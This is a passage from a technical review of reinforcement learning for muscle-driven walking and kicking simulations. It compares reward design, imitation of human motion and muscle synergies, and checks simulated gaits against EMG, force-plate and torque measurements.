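That failure is unsurprising, because the kicking reward is zero until the ball moves, and an untrained policy falls over before it reaches the ball. The successful policy benefited from the recordings, but it was also trained to walk to a target before the ball was introduced. A fairer comparison would use a policy trained in the same stages (standing, walking to a spot, then kicking) without the recordings.

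For the walking stage, with the 80-muscle legs, Simos and colleagues trained a network of the same design from scratch for 5,000 epochs with the target-reaching reward. It learned to stay upright and move towards the target, but it kept its right leg stiff on the ground and pushed itself along with the left. Imitation was therefore unnecessary for getting to the target, but it greatly changed how the model walked.

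Even in this comparison, the amounts of training differ. The pretrained policy had its imitation training plus at least 5,000 epochs on the new task. If the imitation training took 10,000 epochs, as it did for the soccer expert, the network trained from scratch had at most a third as much training in total. Nobody has reported running an equal-compute control, which would train that network for as long as the pretrained policy. If it still dragged a leg after 15,000 epochs, insufficient training would be a much less likely explanation. One would expect the limp to persist, because the reward is the same for a limp as for a walk and a policy that improves in small steps tends to keep the gait it has.

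A separate control would start fine-tuning from a policy that had learned to walk without recordings of human motion. MyoSuite already included such controllers for the leg model. If one of them learned to kick equally well, the scoring benefit would have come from already being able to walk, and human motion would matter mainly for how the gait looks.

Another possible shortcut is to control muscles in groups. To test this, the Servette team recorded the muscle commands in 1,000 episodes and identified patterns in which the commands varied together. Fifty patterns explained 95 per cent of the variance, but when the team restricted the commands to combinations of a limited number of patterns, the policy needed at least 120 to recover 95 per cent of its performance. Small adjustments that contributed little to the variance evidently mattered for staying up or hitting the ball. The policy hadn't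 been trained under this restriction, and one that had might need fewer patterns.

The long training time helps explain why the controls are missing. Training everything up to the kicking policy took about 14 days on one graphics processor and 128 processor threads, not counting the student. Li and colleagues put KINESIS's training at about 10 days on similar hardware, so imitation probably took most of the 14 days. According to the contest's page, MyoChallenge (2025), the second phase lasted from 15 September to 31 October. Repeating the 14 days of training would have taken almost a third of that phase.

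Control experiments are becoming much faster to run. Li and colleagues simulated their 416-muscle model on a graphics processor and completed a billion steps in about 20 hours. At that rate, Expert 1's 512 million steps would take about 10 hours, although the bodies and settings differ. Wang and colleagues plan to use this kind of simulation in future contests and to offer teams pretrained policies from the same project. Every team could then start from human motion. Comparisons with policies trained from scratch would become more important, but teams might run fewer of them.

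### What the kick lacks

In a strong human kick, speed passes down the leg from the hip to the knee to the foot, which moves fastest. The muscles also stretch just before they shorten, which lets them pull harder. Wang and colleagues note that the reward for ball speed doesn't explicitly capture either mechanism, and that the simulated kicks lack the peak speed and accurate aim of elite players.

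The reward is only part of the explanation. The simulator treats tendons as perfectly stiff, so they can't store energy when stretched and release it during the kick. The model also has no arms to swing against the kicking leg. These limits may keep the model from reaching a footballer's full speed under any reward.

The pretraining data also contained no kicks. KINESIS could supply a walk to the ball, but the policy had to learn the leg swing itself, starting from what it had learned for walking. *Banana Kick* (2026), a project with humanoid robots, starts closer to the task. It first trains a policy to imitate recorded human kicks, then uses reinforcement learning to change how the foot meets the ball so that the shot curves. Its reward keeps a motion-tracking term throughout the second stage, whereas Servette removed its tracking term before the model reached the ball.

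## Getting a natural gait without human recordings

Most leading teams between 2017 and 2019 trained without recordings, and some still produced a fairly ordinary walk or run. They added reward terms to penalize faults they noticed, built on policies they had trained earlier, or relied on effort and the body's physical limits to shape the gait. Recordings are less useful when these methods work well.

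### Writing the gait into the reward

In the 2017 running contest, a team from deepsense.ai began with a model that jumped like a kangaroo, moving both legs together. The team describes two fixes in its chapter of Kidziński, Mohanty and colleagues (2018), *Learning to Run challenge solutions*. Holding each muscle command for four simulation steps produced the first policies that stepped with alternate legs, but these policies kept one leg straight. The team then added a reward for keeping the knee angle within a set range. The gait improved and training became much faster.

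Several teams wrote similar reward terms in 2018. The tenth-placed team, whose models had hardly bent their knees, rewarded bending up to 0.4 radians, or 23 degrees. A walking person's knee bends by about 60 degrees as the leg swings forward, so this term covers only part of the movement and doesn't specify when the knee should bend. The ninth-placed team trained with five reward functions in sequence, one of which was meant to make the legs alternate.

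The Alibaba team, which came fifth, had a model that crossed its legs like scissors and walked sideways. Against the crossed legs, it penalised the distance by which either foot strayed over the body's midline. Against the sideways walk, it used a penalty equivalent to

$$p=1-\cos(\theta-\varphi)$$

where $\theta$ is the direction the pelvis faces and $\varphi$ is the requested direction of travel, both as angles about the vertical axis. A model that faces the requested direction loses nothing, and the penalty grows as the pelvis turns away from it:

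| Pelvis turned away by | Penalty per step |
|---|---|
| 0° | 0 |
| 22.5° | 0.08 |
| 45° | 0.29 |
| 90° (walking like a crab) | 1 |
| 180° (walking backwards) | 2 |

The team doesn't give the weight of this penalty. If it had been subtracted in full from the contest's reward, the Dancer, NNAISENSE's backward walker, would have lost nearly 2,000 points per episode. The one-legged Jumper would have lost almost nothing as long as it faced the way it was hopping, and the penalty for crossed legs probably wouldn't have affected it either. Each penalty term removes a fault that the designer has already seen, so someone has to watch the model to find others.

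Leaving out a reward term can produce an unnatural gait, as in the third-placed entry of 2019. Akimov (2019), in *Distributed Soft Actor-Critic with Multivariate Reward Representation and Knowledge Distillation*, combined seven reward terms, including penalties for crossed legs and for missing the requested velocity, and a bonus for moving in the requested direction. None of the terms he added depended on which way the body faced, and according to Song and colleagues, the model often side-stepped towards its target.

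### Bonuses, penalties and "fake rewards"

Mattias Ljungström, who came fourth in 2018, penalised straight knees, crossed legs, legs that pointed sideways, and a pelvis or feet that pointed away from the requested direction. He explains in Kidziński and colleagues that he used only penalties because, in trials with positive rewards, the agent would optimise "towards fake rewards".

He doesn't say which bonuses he tried, but a bonus could have rewarded standing still under his own scoring. He had changed the speed penalty so that standing still earned −2 points per step. With a 3-point bonus for bent knees, a model could earn +1 per step by standing still with its knees bent. If he instead penalized straight knees by 3 points, the same model would still earn −2.

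The two versions differ by a constant 3 points per step, so over full-length episodes they rank any two gaits in the same order. The constant matters because a fall ends the episode. The bonus makes each extra second upright worth more, so a policy that still falls when it attempts to walk forfeits more points. Penalties carry the opposite risk, since a model that loses points at every step can lose fewer by falling early. Ljungström capped the gait penalties at 9 points in total and reports no such problem, but he suspects they limited exploration that might have found a better gait.

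In 2017, Adam Stelmaszczyk and Piotr Jarosik used a much smaller bonus of 0.01 points per time step, partly to help the model take its first step. With one of the three algorithms they tried, the model instead stood still for all 1,000 time steps and received 10 points.

Akimov also tried a bonus for bending the knees. When its weight was high, the policy got stuck with the knees constantly bent, and when it was low, the bonus had no effect, so he dropped it. The same idea had worked for the deepsense.ai team, so the right weight may lie in a narrow range that the designer has to find by trial and error.

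### Reusing an earlier policy

The deepsense.ai team found that small networks learned to walk more easily but coped poorly with obstacles. It therefore kept a trained small network fixed and mixed its muscle commands with those of a larger network that was still learning:

$$a=\alpha\,a_{\text{old}}+(1-\alpha)\,a_{\text{new}}$$

The team called this policy blending. With $\alpha$ around 0.1, the old network had little direct control. If it fully activated a muscle and the new network left that muscle at rest, the muscle received a command of only 0.1. The model still roughly kept the old walking style. The old network may have helped mainly early in training, when a faint walking rhythm is a better start than random commands. In some runs the team later set $\alpha$ to zero, so only the new network controlled the muscles.

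Blending outperformed retraining the old policy on the obstacle course. It also outperformed cloning the old policy and training the copy further, which at best matched the original. But blending passes on the old policy's gait, which in this case had already needed the knee reward.

To obtain a better gait, the 2018 winners, from Baidu, first trained a model to run as fast as it could. It reached more than 4 metres per second with what they considered a natural, human-like gait. When they switched the target speed directly to 1.25 metres per second, the model fell less than one trained from scratch but still moved unnaturally. They therefore lowered the speed in five stages, starting each from the policy trained in the previous one.

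The resulting policy could walk at only one speed. To prepare it for changing velocity requests, the team recorded it walking at 1.25 metres per second, replaced the requested velocities in the recordings with random ones, and retrained the network to give the same muscle commands whatever velocity was requested. They then used reinforcement learning to train it to follow the requests.

The team compared this final stage with training from scratch, using the same network and three runs of each. The curriculum gave higher and steadier scores and a walk that looked natural to the team, while those trained from scratch walked like crabs. This is good evidence that the starting policy affects the gait, though the curriculum runs also had the benefit of the earlier training. The team wrote that the question of why running first leads to a better gait was "not yet fully answered". Song and colleagues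 suggested that there are fewer ways to move very fast than to move slowly. This is plausible, but nobody tested it by starting from an odd fast gait or a natural slow one.

### Effort in the 2019 contest

For 2019 the organisers based the reward on earlier simulations that had produced human-like walking. Song and colleagues give the formula, which in simplified notation is

$$\sum_{\text{time steps}}0.1+\sum_{\text{footsteps}}\big(10\,T-3\,c_v-c_e\big)+\sum_{\text{targets}}500$$

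Here $T$ is the duration of a footstep in seconds. The velocity cost $c_v$ is the distance in metres between where the pelvis ended up after the footstep and where the requested velocities would have taken it. The effort cost $c_e$ adds up the squared activations of all 22 muscles over the footstep.

A half-second footstep earns 5 points before penalties. If the pelvis moves 0.1 metres per second too slowly on average during the step, it ends up 5 centimetres short, and the penalty is 0.15 points. Variations in speed are not penalized if the average is right. A perfect 25-second episode earns 250 points for staying up, 250 for the footsteps and 1,000 for reaching two targets.

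The winner averaged 1490, so its penalties totalled about 10 points. Even if they were all for effort, the average squared activation was at most 0.018, equivalent to every muscle working at about 13 per cent of its maximum. The Dancer's figure in 2018 was about 0.36, twenty times as high, on a slightly different body. In this case, a more natural gait coincided with low effort.

But the effort penalty alone didn't produce that gait. In *Efficient and Robust Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-based Value Expansion* (2019), the winning team reports that it again trained the model to run first and then slowed it down. A large muscle penalty made the model less flexible and more likely to fall, so the team left the penalty out at first and added it once the model could walk. Like the other two leading teams, the team used no recordings.

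The winner's lead of 143 points over the second team is also weak evidence that the reward favoured its gait. The organisers averaged five trials, so missing one target in one trial would lower a team's score by 100 points. Avoiding falls was probably more important. The winning team's policy fell in 1.3 per cent of 5,000 test episodes, compared with 15 per cent for an earlier version trained with a more standard algorithm. Most teams never reached the stage of refining a gait. The fourth-placed entry has 285 points on AIcrowd's results page.

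### Walking from speed, effort and pain

The most thorough attempt to do without recordings came after these contests. Schumacher, Geijtenbeek and colleagues (2023), in *Natural and Robust Walking using Reinforcement Learning without Demonstrations*, trained four muscle models with the same three-part reward:

$$r=r_{\text{vel}}-c_{\text{effort}}-c_{\text{pain}}$$

The velocity term is $\exp(-(v-1.2)^2)$ below the target of 1.2 metres per second and 1 above it. Standing still earns 24 per cent of the maximum, compared with 84 per cent in 2018. The effort term penalises the cube of muscle activity, abrupt changes in the commands and the number of muscles in use. The pain term penalises joints forced past their limits and forces under a foot that exceed 1.2 times body weight. Without the pain term, a model can save effort by bending its knee backwards against the joint's limit and resting on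 the straight leg.

The 2019 winners had found that a strong effort penalty from the start ruined training. Schumacher and colleagues automated the solution with a penalty on muscle activity whose weight starts at zero, rises when the policy has performed well for some time, and falls again when performance drops.

The researchers trained their policies without human recordings but used the recordings to choose the weights of the other penalties. They measured how human-like a gait was by the share of the stride during which the simulated curves stayed within one standard deviation of the human average. They also used the recordings to select the policy they reported, which was the most human-like one saved at any point in ten training runs.

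| Model and controller | Muscles | Match with human data | Distance on uneven ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional, hand-designed reflexes | 18 | 0.68 | 2.5 m |
| Two-dimensional, learned | 18 | 0.67 | 10.4 m |
| Three-dimensional, learned | 22 | 0.73 | 5.6 m |
| Three-dimensional with moving trunk, learned | 90 | 0.50 | 10.6 m |
| MyoSuite's legs, learned | 80 | 0.43 | not tested |

If human gait curves are roughly normally distributed, a randomly chosen healthy person would also be within one standard deviation about 68 per cent of the time. By this measure, the two simpler models walk about as normally as a typical person. The two detailed ones don't, although a curve that is only slightly shifted can lower the figure a lot. The measure is also fairly coarse: Schumacher and colleagues judged the reflex controller's gait more natural than the learned one on the same body, with almost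 identical figures. (The reflex controller was much worse on uneven ground.)

The 80-muscle leg model swayed from side to side, and its ground force lacked the two peaks of a human step. Schumacher and colleagues suspect the cause is the simulator, which has rigid tendons and simpler foot contact than the one they used for the other models. If they are right, no effort term will fully correct this model's gait.

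They also tried penalising metabolic energy instead of muscle activity, and keeping the effort weight constant. These changes sometimes produced low muscle activity but moved the gait further from the human data. They conjecture that an incentive to save energy isn't enough to produce a human-like gait when the learning algorithm is so flexible. Prescribing a rhythm for the hips or holding certain joints at set angles made the gait stable but not natural, and kept the policy from reducing its effort. This is evidence against hand-written gait terms, at least as a substitute for an effort penalty.

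Their running experiments also complicate the explanation for the 2018 curriculum. When they dropped the effort term and rewarded only top speed, the models often crossed their legs, knocked them together and hopped, until a penalty for such collisions stopped it. Training for speed can therefore also produce odd gaits, and a curriculum that began with one might have carried it over into walking.

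### Work since 2025

Schumacher and colleagues published their results in a journal as *Emergence of natural and robust bipedal walking* (2025), but other researchers consider the problem unsolved. *Reduced-Order Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Demonstration-Free Humanoid Locomotion* (2025) calls natural walking without motion capture an open challenge. *Muscle Synergy Priors Enhance Biomechanical Fidelity in Predictive Musculoskeletal Locomotion Simulation* (2026) describes a persistent gap between plausible-looking motion and measured biomechanics, and tries to narrow it by making the policy control muscles in groups.

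Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reflex-Informed Neuromuscular Reinforcement Learning for Muscle-Driven Locomotion*, argue that a task reward leaves the coordination of the muscles open and that learning needn't rediscover it. They start with a reflex controller, which calculates each muscle's command from slightly delayed muscle lengths, speeds and forces and from the tilt of the trunk. The learned policy adjusts only four of the controller's settings, which affect the swing of the hip, the support of the knee and the push of the ankle:

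$$p_i(t)=p_{i,0}\,\big(1+0.5\,a_i(t)\big)$$

An output $a_i$ of 0 leaves a setting at its original value, and an output of 1 raises it by half. They report joint movements and ground forces closer to human ones at several speeds, and a policy that copes with pushes and weakened muscles without retraining. Their 18-muscle model moves in only two dimensions, so it could not have walked sideways under any reward. The result doesn't yet show that four adjustments are enough for a body that can turn and fall sideways.

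In *FreeMusco*, Kim and Lee (2025) address bodies whose movement is impractical or impossible to record. They trained three characters with 120 muscles each: a human, an ostrich and an invented "Chimanoid" with long arms and short legs, which has no real counterpart to record. Their method compares some quantities, such as speed, with their targets over a short period instead of at every moment, much as the 2019 contest did over each footstep. The human walked on two legs and the Chimanoid tended to walk on all fours, although Kim and Lee had not specified either gait.

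### Compute, labour and evidence

Hand-written terms didn't necessarily save computing time. The Alibaba team needed up to three days on 134 processor cores, or about 9,600 CPU-hours, to score 9901, while Rane scored 9853 with a recording and 100 CPU-hours. Aditya Bhatt's 2018 entry showed that a better algorithm can close much of that gap. *Sample Efficient Ensemble Learning with Catalyst.RL* (Kolesnikov and Khrulkov, 2020) describes the 2019 runner-up entry, which passed 1,000 points without recordings after six hours on 40 processor threads. But it was one of the entries that side-stepped, so the comparison covers only the computing time needed to reach a score, not to produce a natural gait.

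The designer's time is harder to measure. The deepsense.ai team ran about 5,000 experiments lasting up to 72 hours each, though only some of them concerned the gait. Baidu's team chose the stages of its curriculum by hand. Schumacher and colleagues also tried many terms that failed, but their final weights worked on all four bodies, so later users can skip most of that work. Using a recording replaces some of this tuning with the work of fitting the movement to the model, which must be repeated for each new body.

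Nearly all the competition teams judged naturalness by eye, including Rane, who had a recording to compare with. Schumacher and colleagues measured it, but on the best policy from ten runs. Results for KINESIS, the imitation policy behind the 2025 soccer entry, are in different units because they give the distance between the model and the clip it was following. The smallest version of KINESIS and Schumacher and colleagues' weakest result both used legs with 80 muscles. Measuring how much of KINESIS's stride falls within the normal human range, at the same speed, would show how much better imitation does with those legs.

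All of these methods depend on someone's idea of how people should walk. A knee bonus rewards one feature of the gait, and a sideways penalty discourages one fault. The curriculum helps only if the model's fast run is a good starting point for a slower gait. Schumacher and colleagues used more general terms, but they set the limit on foot force so that the penalty would vanish near a natural gait, and they chose the other weights by comparison with human data. For an amputee with a new prosthesis, there may be no such data and no recording to imitate. An effort-based reward can still produce a prediction, but a match of 0.43 for healthy legs is a poor basis for trusting it.

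## Checking what the recording did not specify: muscle activity and forces

A policy trained to match recorded joint angles usually matches them well, but this is only weak evidence that its muscles work like a person's. A better test is to compare the policy with people on quantities that were not part of its reward. Researchers can measure the timing of people's muscle activity, the forces under their feet, the energy used in walking and the response to a push, and can calculate the torques at the joints. A policy that matches these without being trained on them has probably learned something about human movement beyond the recorded poses.

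### One knee angle, two muscle patterns

The knee in the account of computed muscle control needed a torque of 20 newton-metres, and the muscles on each side of it had a lever arm of 4 centimetres. Suppose this knee has to stay bent at 20 degrees, and each muscle group can pull with at most 5,000 newtons in that position. A relaxed leg uses the extensors alone, while a braced leg tenses both sides:

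| | Relaxed | Braced |
|---|---|---|
| Knee angle | 20° | 20° |
| Extensor force (activation) | 500 N (0.1) | 1,500 N (0.3) |
| Flexor force (activation) | 0 N (0) | 1,000 N (0.2) |
| Net torque | 20 Nm | 20 Nm |
| Imitation reward | 1 | 1 |
| Effort (sum of squared activations) | 0.01 | 0.13 |
| Muscle force pressing the joint together | 500 N | 2,500 N |

The braced knee takes 13 times the effort. If the muscles pull roughly along the leg, it also carries five times the load, which for a 75-kilogram person means a rise from 0.7 to 3.4 times body weight. Rane wanted to reduce knee load in his work on osteoarthritis, and a model that matched every joint angle could still badly misestimate it.

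A policy can benefit from bracing because tensing opposing muscles together stiffens a joint, so disturbances move it less and the model stays closer to the recording. An effort penalty discourages this but may be too small. *Myodyssey* (Yuan and Zhou, 2026) subtracts a tenth of the mean squared muscle command from the reward. In the example, this penalty is 0.0065 points per step for the braced knee and 0.0005 for the relaxed one. Under the *DeepMimic* pose term, reducing the knee's error from 4 degrees to zero would offset the difference.

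Yuan and Zhou also measure the wasted effort. They calculate the smallest sum of squared activations that would produce the same joint torques, and report how far the policy's own sum exceeds it. For the braced knee, the excess is 1,200 per cent. They trained two policies for a 354-muscle body with the same effort penalty. The first received every muscle's activation as an input, and its excess was 232 per cent. The second received only the joint torques that the muscles produced, and its excess was 38 per cent. The extra effort did not make the first policy more accurate. It stayed within a strict 15-centimetre limit on 79.3 per cent of the test recordings, against 85.1 per cent for the second. The human excess isn't necessarily zero, though, because people also brace in unstable or unfamiliar tasks, and practice reduces this without eliminating it.

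### What each measurement can show

Electromyography (EMG) records a muscle's electrical activity, usually through electrodes on the skin. The size of the signal depends partly on the electrodes and the tissue beneath them, so researchers generally rescale it and compare its rise and fall over a stride with the simulated muscle's activity. They usually measure the match with Pearson's correlation coefficient, $r$, which is 1 when the two curves have the same shape and near 0 when they are unrelated. A low value can mean that the simulated muscle is active at the wrong time.

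Correlation doesn't detect constant bracing, because adding the same amount to a whole curve leaves $r$ unchanged. In the knee example, both activations are 0.2 higher in the braced leg. Keeping that extra 0.2 throughout the stride wouldn't change a policy's correlation with EMG.

Ground forces are only a partly independent check on a policy rewarded for imitation, because the motion largely determines their total. If the centre of mass of a 75-kilogram body accelerates upwards at 1 metre per second squared, the ground must push up with about 810 newtons, whatever the muscles do. A policy that copies the motion accurately in a body of the right mass will therefore get the total nearly right. But when both feet are on the ground, the motion doesn't determine how they share the force, as Jammot and Özdil (2026) point out in *ImpedanceMimic*. Each foot could carry 405 newtons, or one could carry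 600 and the other 210. Force plates under each foot can show whether a model favours one leg, hits the ground too hard or gets support from an artificial force.

Joint torques show which joints do the work, for example whether a model pushes itself forwards from the hip where a person uses the ankle. They don't reveal bracing, since the two knees in the example have the same torque.

Bracing does raise energy use, which researchers can estimate in people from the oxygen they consume. In *Simulation of Adaptive Running with Flexible Sports Prosthesis using Reinforcement Learning*, Shimane and Yamamoto (2026) used energy to check their simulation in a situation they had not recorded. They trained a model to copy a 15-year-old runner with a below-knee amputation, then changed the stiffness of the simulated running blade. The energy cost per distance was consistent with published values, although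 the reward had no energy term. The model had motors at its joints. An artificial force kept its pelvis from tilting or drifting sideways, so the check didn't cover sideways balance.

Pushes test what the policy does when it can't follow the recording. A sideways push of 100 newtons for a fifth of a second gives a 75-kilogram body a speed of about 0.27 metres per second. A person might recover with a wider step, which a recording of undisturbed walking doesn't contain. The timing of the muscle response and the position of the next step are better evidence of a human-like response than staying upright, because a braced model resists the push better and simulated policies often react without the delay of human nerves.

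### KINESIS and MuscleMimic compared with people

Yuan and Zhou list ten muscle-driven imitation methods, including their own. For eight of them, researchers compared simulated muscle activity with EMG, in two cases only by looking at the curves.

Simos and colleagues made one of the more systematic comparisons, using KINESIS. They averaged each simulated leg muscle's activity over the stride and correlated it with EMG from nine people walking forwards. They also correlated EMG between people, for all 36 pairs. A model that reached the correlation between people would predict someone's muscle activity as well as another person's EMG does.

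KINESIS fell short of that level but did significantly better than DynSyn, which controls muscles in groups, and DEP-RL, which uses an exploration method for bodies with many muscles. Both used the same 80-muscle legs but no recordings. KINESIS's joint angles were only slightly closer to the human ones than theirs were, so a more human gait explains at most part of its advantage in muscle activity. Simos and colleagues see this as support for their hypothesis that imitation also improves muscle patterns. But KINESIS's reward also penalised muscle activity, and the three controllers differed in other ways. A policy trained with the same penalty and no recordings would help separate the effect of imitation from that of the penalty.

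The EMG comparison also hinted at a fault that did not show up in the tracking results. The version with abdominal muscles matched human EMG less well than the simpler leg model, although it followed new clips about as closely. Collaborators later found that the upper body in this version was unrealistically heavy, which may explain the poorer match.

Li and colleagues checked more quantities for their full-body policy, MuscleMimic. For walking at about 1.2 metres per second, the correlation with human averages was 0.90 for hip, knee and ankle angles and 0.79 for joint torques. The ground force had the two peaks of a human step, one as the leg takes the body's weight and one as it pushes off. For running, the correlation for joint angles was 0.81, and the ground force had a single peak early in the step.

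Simulated muscle activity agreed much less well with measurements. For eight muscles of the right leg, its correlation with EMG ranged from 0.2 to 0.6, depending on the muscle, the training run and the balance between tracking and energy in the reward. The highest correlations were similar to those between different people's EMG. Static optimisation, the least-effort step in computed muscle control, did about as well. Reinforcement learning therefore had no clear advantage in predicting muscle activity, even though it had to keep the whole body upright.

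Li and colleagues attribute the variation to muscle redundancy, because a reward based on joint angles does not favor the human pattern of activation. Some of the disagreement may also come from comparing different people, since the motion clips and the EMG had different sources.

Li and colleagues' vertical jump is a more extreme case because they made every muscle five times as strong to make up for the model's stiff tendons. The simulated muscle forces are therefore of little use for predicting a person's, even if the jump looks right.

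### The same walk under three rewards

Wei, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Whole-Body Human Musculoskeletal Behavior Emulation for Specificity and Diversity*, avoided the problem of comparing different people. They took the motion, ground forces and EMG from one man in the Gait120 dataset, whose height and weight nearly matched those of their 700-muscle model. They then trained sets of policies to copy his walk under three rewards:

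| Reward | EMG correlation, average of ten muscles (range) | Ground-force correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.479 (0.006–0.897) | 0.853 |
| Imitation and low muscle power | 0.566 (0.232–0.877) | 0.840 |
| Imitation and matching EMG | 0.973 (0.907–0.995) | 0.833 |

All three rewards produced very similar joint angles, close to the man's. With imitation alone, at least one muscle's activity had practically no relation to his, so differences between people can't fully explain weak EMG agreement. The ground forces were equally good in every case or, if anything, marginally better for the policies whose muscle activity was least human.

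The power penalty multiplies each muscle's force by the speed at which the muscle changes length. A muscle that pulls hard without changing length adds nothing to the penalty, so the braced knee would go unpenalized. This may be one reason the penalty improved the EMG correlation so little.

The 0.973 shows that the model can reproduce this walk with nearly human muscle timing. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't validate the policy, because matching the EMG was part of the reward. Training on seven of the muscles and testing on the other three would be a fairer check. Wei and colleagues also found that the EMG reward can make tracking worse at related joints such as the ankle.

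A policy rewarded for matching measured forces can still be tested on force data from other people. Jammot and Özdil rewarded a policy for matching force-plate measurements from 107 people, then tested it on 22 others, giving it only their motion. The policy controls motors at the joints and adjusts their stiffness and damping as it moves. Across all 129 people, it reproduced movement and forces more accurately than comparable policies that had fixed stiffness, set joint torques directly or controlled 80 muscles, so simulating muscles evidently doesn't guarantee more accurate ground forces.

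### Walking after a stroke or an amputation

Healthy volunteers supplied most of these comparisons, whereas most of the 467 people in the KinTwin recordings had movement impairments. Cotton trained the policy on 426 of them and tested it on the other 41. Some of the tests took place on a walkway that detects when and where each foot lands. Cotton reports these errors for the version with joint motors and for a second version with 92 leg muscles:

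| | Joint motors | Leg muscles |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings not completed | 3.8% | 9.6% |
| Average joint-angle error | 0.65° | 1.68° |
| Ankle-angle error | 0.7° | 3.5° |
| Error in time of foot contact | 80 ms | 120 ms |
| Error in time of foot lift-off | 71 ms | 135 ms |
| Stride-length error | 20 mm | 29 mm |

These results show that one policy can copy many kinds of unusual movement, including that of people outside its training data. The foot timing is less impressive, since 120 milliseconds is 11 per cent of a 1.1-second stride. Cotton considers such timing generally good enough to divide a walk into strides, but probably too coarse to measure clinically important differences within them.

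KinTwin also estimated different muscle activity on the two sides of the body. In one person with weakness on the right after a stroke, the right knee bent less and the model used a right hamstring muscle less. This is plausible, but a knee that bends less would usually need less pull from the hamstrings in any model, so the asymmetry could follow from the joint angles without matching the patient's own muscle activity. *Muscle Synergy Priors Enhance Biomechanical Fidelity in Predictive Musculoskeletal Locomotion Simulation* cites studies in which people activate more muscles together after a stroke, in fewer distinct groups. A policy could copy their movement without reproducing this change in muscle coordination.

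There are other reasons to be cautious about KinTwin's forces. Some muscles reached their maximum activation during regular walking. Cotton scaled the length of each body segment to the person, but not its mass. If the model weighs 75 kilograms and the patient 100, its torques will be about a quarter too low even when every joint angle is right. Both versions could also use the artificial force on the pelvis, and any weight that force supports is missing from the estimated leg forces.

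Cotton had not yet compared the forces with force-plate measurements or the muscle activity with EMG recordings. Some participants wore EMG sensors, and Cotton suggests using their data in the reward. Testing the muscle activity against EMG would then require leaving some of these participants out of the training data.

### Limiting the muscle commands with human data

Human data can also restrict the muscle commands and leave the pose free. The team behind *Muscle Synergy Priors* recorded ten strides from one 28-year-old man and estimated the activity of 40 muscles in his right leg, choosing the estimates that kept muscle commands small. It then condensed them into ten synergies with fixed muscle weights. The policy sets only the strength $s_i$ of each synergy, and the activation of muscle $j$ is

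$$a_j=\sum_{i=1}^{10}s_iH_{ij}$$

where $H_{ij}$ is the weight of that muscle in synergy $i$. If a synergy includes two calf muscles with weights of 0.8 and 0.6, a strength of 0.5 activates them at 0.4 and 0.3. The policy can't use that synergy to activate only one of them. With ten synergies per leg and ten separately controlled trunk muscles, it sends 30 commands instead of 90.

The team trained this policy and one that controlled all 90 muscles separately. Both had the same reward for following a requested speed with little effort, without forcing the joints or falling, and neither had an imitation reward. The policy with free control earned the higher reward, but it agreed less well with human measurements:

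| | Free control | Synergies |
|---|---|---|
| Muscles whose EMG correlation was outside the human range (of 8) | 5 | 0 |
| Errors over 2 times the typical difference between people | 39 | 31 |
| Errors over 3 times | 23 | 7 |
| Errors over 5 times | 7 | 0 |

The last three rows show the number of errors in joint angles, torques and ground forces across four parts of the stride, at different speeds and on different slopes. The synergies mainly prevented the extreme errors. With free control, the error in knee angle during the swing phase reached eight times the typical difference between people. Moderate errors were still common with synergies, and the error in hip angle was larger than with free control.

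This is fairly strong evidence that the restriction helped, because the body and reward were the same and the comparison data came from other people. Servette's soccer policy, trained without such a restriction, needed at least 120 muscle patterns. Here, ten per leg were enough for walking at 0.7 to 1.8 metres per second and on slopes of 5 degrees.

Synergies don't rule out bracing, because a policy can activate opposing synergies at the same time. They also came from a least-effort estimate of one healthy man's muscle activity, so they may not suit other people or movements well. For patients, the team suggests using synergies that reflect the impairment instead.

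### A checklist for imitation-trained entries

| Check | Fault it would expose |
|---|---|
| Correlate muscle activity with EMG kept out of training, and give the correlation between people alongside | Muscles that work at the wrong point in the stride |
| Compare effort with the least that would give the same joint torques | Opposing muscles that brace a joint |
| Compare the force under each foot with force-plate data | Uneven loading, or a foot that lands too hard or at the wrong time |
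| Compare joint torques with those of the recorded person | A wrong body mass, or a hip that does the ankle's work |
| List artificial forces and changes to muscle strength, then repeat the test without them | A body too weak to make the movement by itself |
| Push the model, and compare its next step and muscle delays with people's | Bracing, or reactions faster than human nerves allow |
| Repeat the checks on several training runs | A good match that depends on a lucky run |

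## Whether imitation repairs the task reward or adds another proxy

Whether human motion data repairs an incomplete reward depends on the objective at the end of training. Some designers reward closeness to the data throughout. Others use the data only to help the policy find a good gait, or to limit what it can do.

### Three uses of human data

| Use | Example | What training finally optimises | What a policy can exploit |
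|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent reward term | MuscleMimic | Closeness to the data, plus any task reward | Gaps in either measure, and the rate at which one trades for the other |
| Temporary aid to search | Rane's first phase, Servette's pretraining | The task reward alone | The gaps that were there before |
| Restriction | Muscle synergies estimated from a person | The task reward, within the restriction | Any gap that the restriction leaves open |

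When the imitation term stays in the reward, the weights determine how much speed accuracy the policy gives up to match human motion more closely. If imitation is only a temporary aid, the final reward doesn't depend on human motion, and hopping on one leg scores as well as it did under the task reward alone. If the gait is still natural at the end, that is because training started from a natural gait and didn't move far from it.

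If a restriction prevents the policy from producing a muscle pattern, the policy can't use that pattern to gain speed, however much speed is rewarded. The drawback is that if the restriction excludes a useful pattern, such as one that an amputee needs, no reward can bring it back.

The 2025 table tennis track gives some competition evidence on restrictions, though not from human recordings. Wang and colleagues describe three leading entries with similar success rates:

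| Team | What the policy controlled | Successful returns | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| ActingAI | Joint positions, from which a formula computed muscle commands | 64% | 0.13 |
| BioSyn | Muscles, through a separate subnetwork for each body region | 60% | 0.13 |
| LNSGroup | All muscles freely | 61% | 0.85 |

The unrestricted policy used more than six times the effort for about the same result. Wang and colleagues attribute the extra effort to the policy's freedom, but add that restrictions also stop a policy from discovering new muscle combinations. The teams differed in many other ways, and the task was hitting a ball with one arm, not walking. Still, a policy could evidently succeed at the task while wasting a lot of effort.

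### The case for repair

The argument that imitation repairs the task reward is that the reward can score very different gaits almost equally, so something else has to choose between them. Under the 2018 formula, walking backwards and hopping differed by only 5.5 points in 10,000. The problem isn't limited to that formula. Li and colleagues, who built MuscleMimic, write that policies trained on high-level, sparse objectives often end up with peculiar gaits or unrealistic postures.

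The argument then assumes that people solve the same mechanical problem as the model. Both must keep a heavy trunk above two legs, using muscles that can only pull. People have practised this for years, so their solution should suit a similar body.

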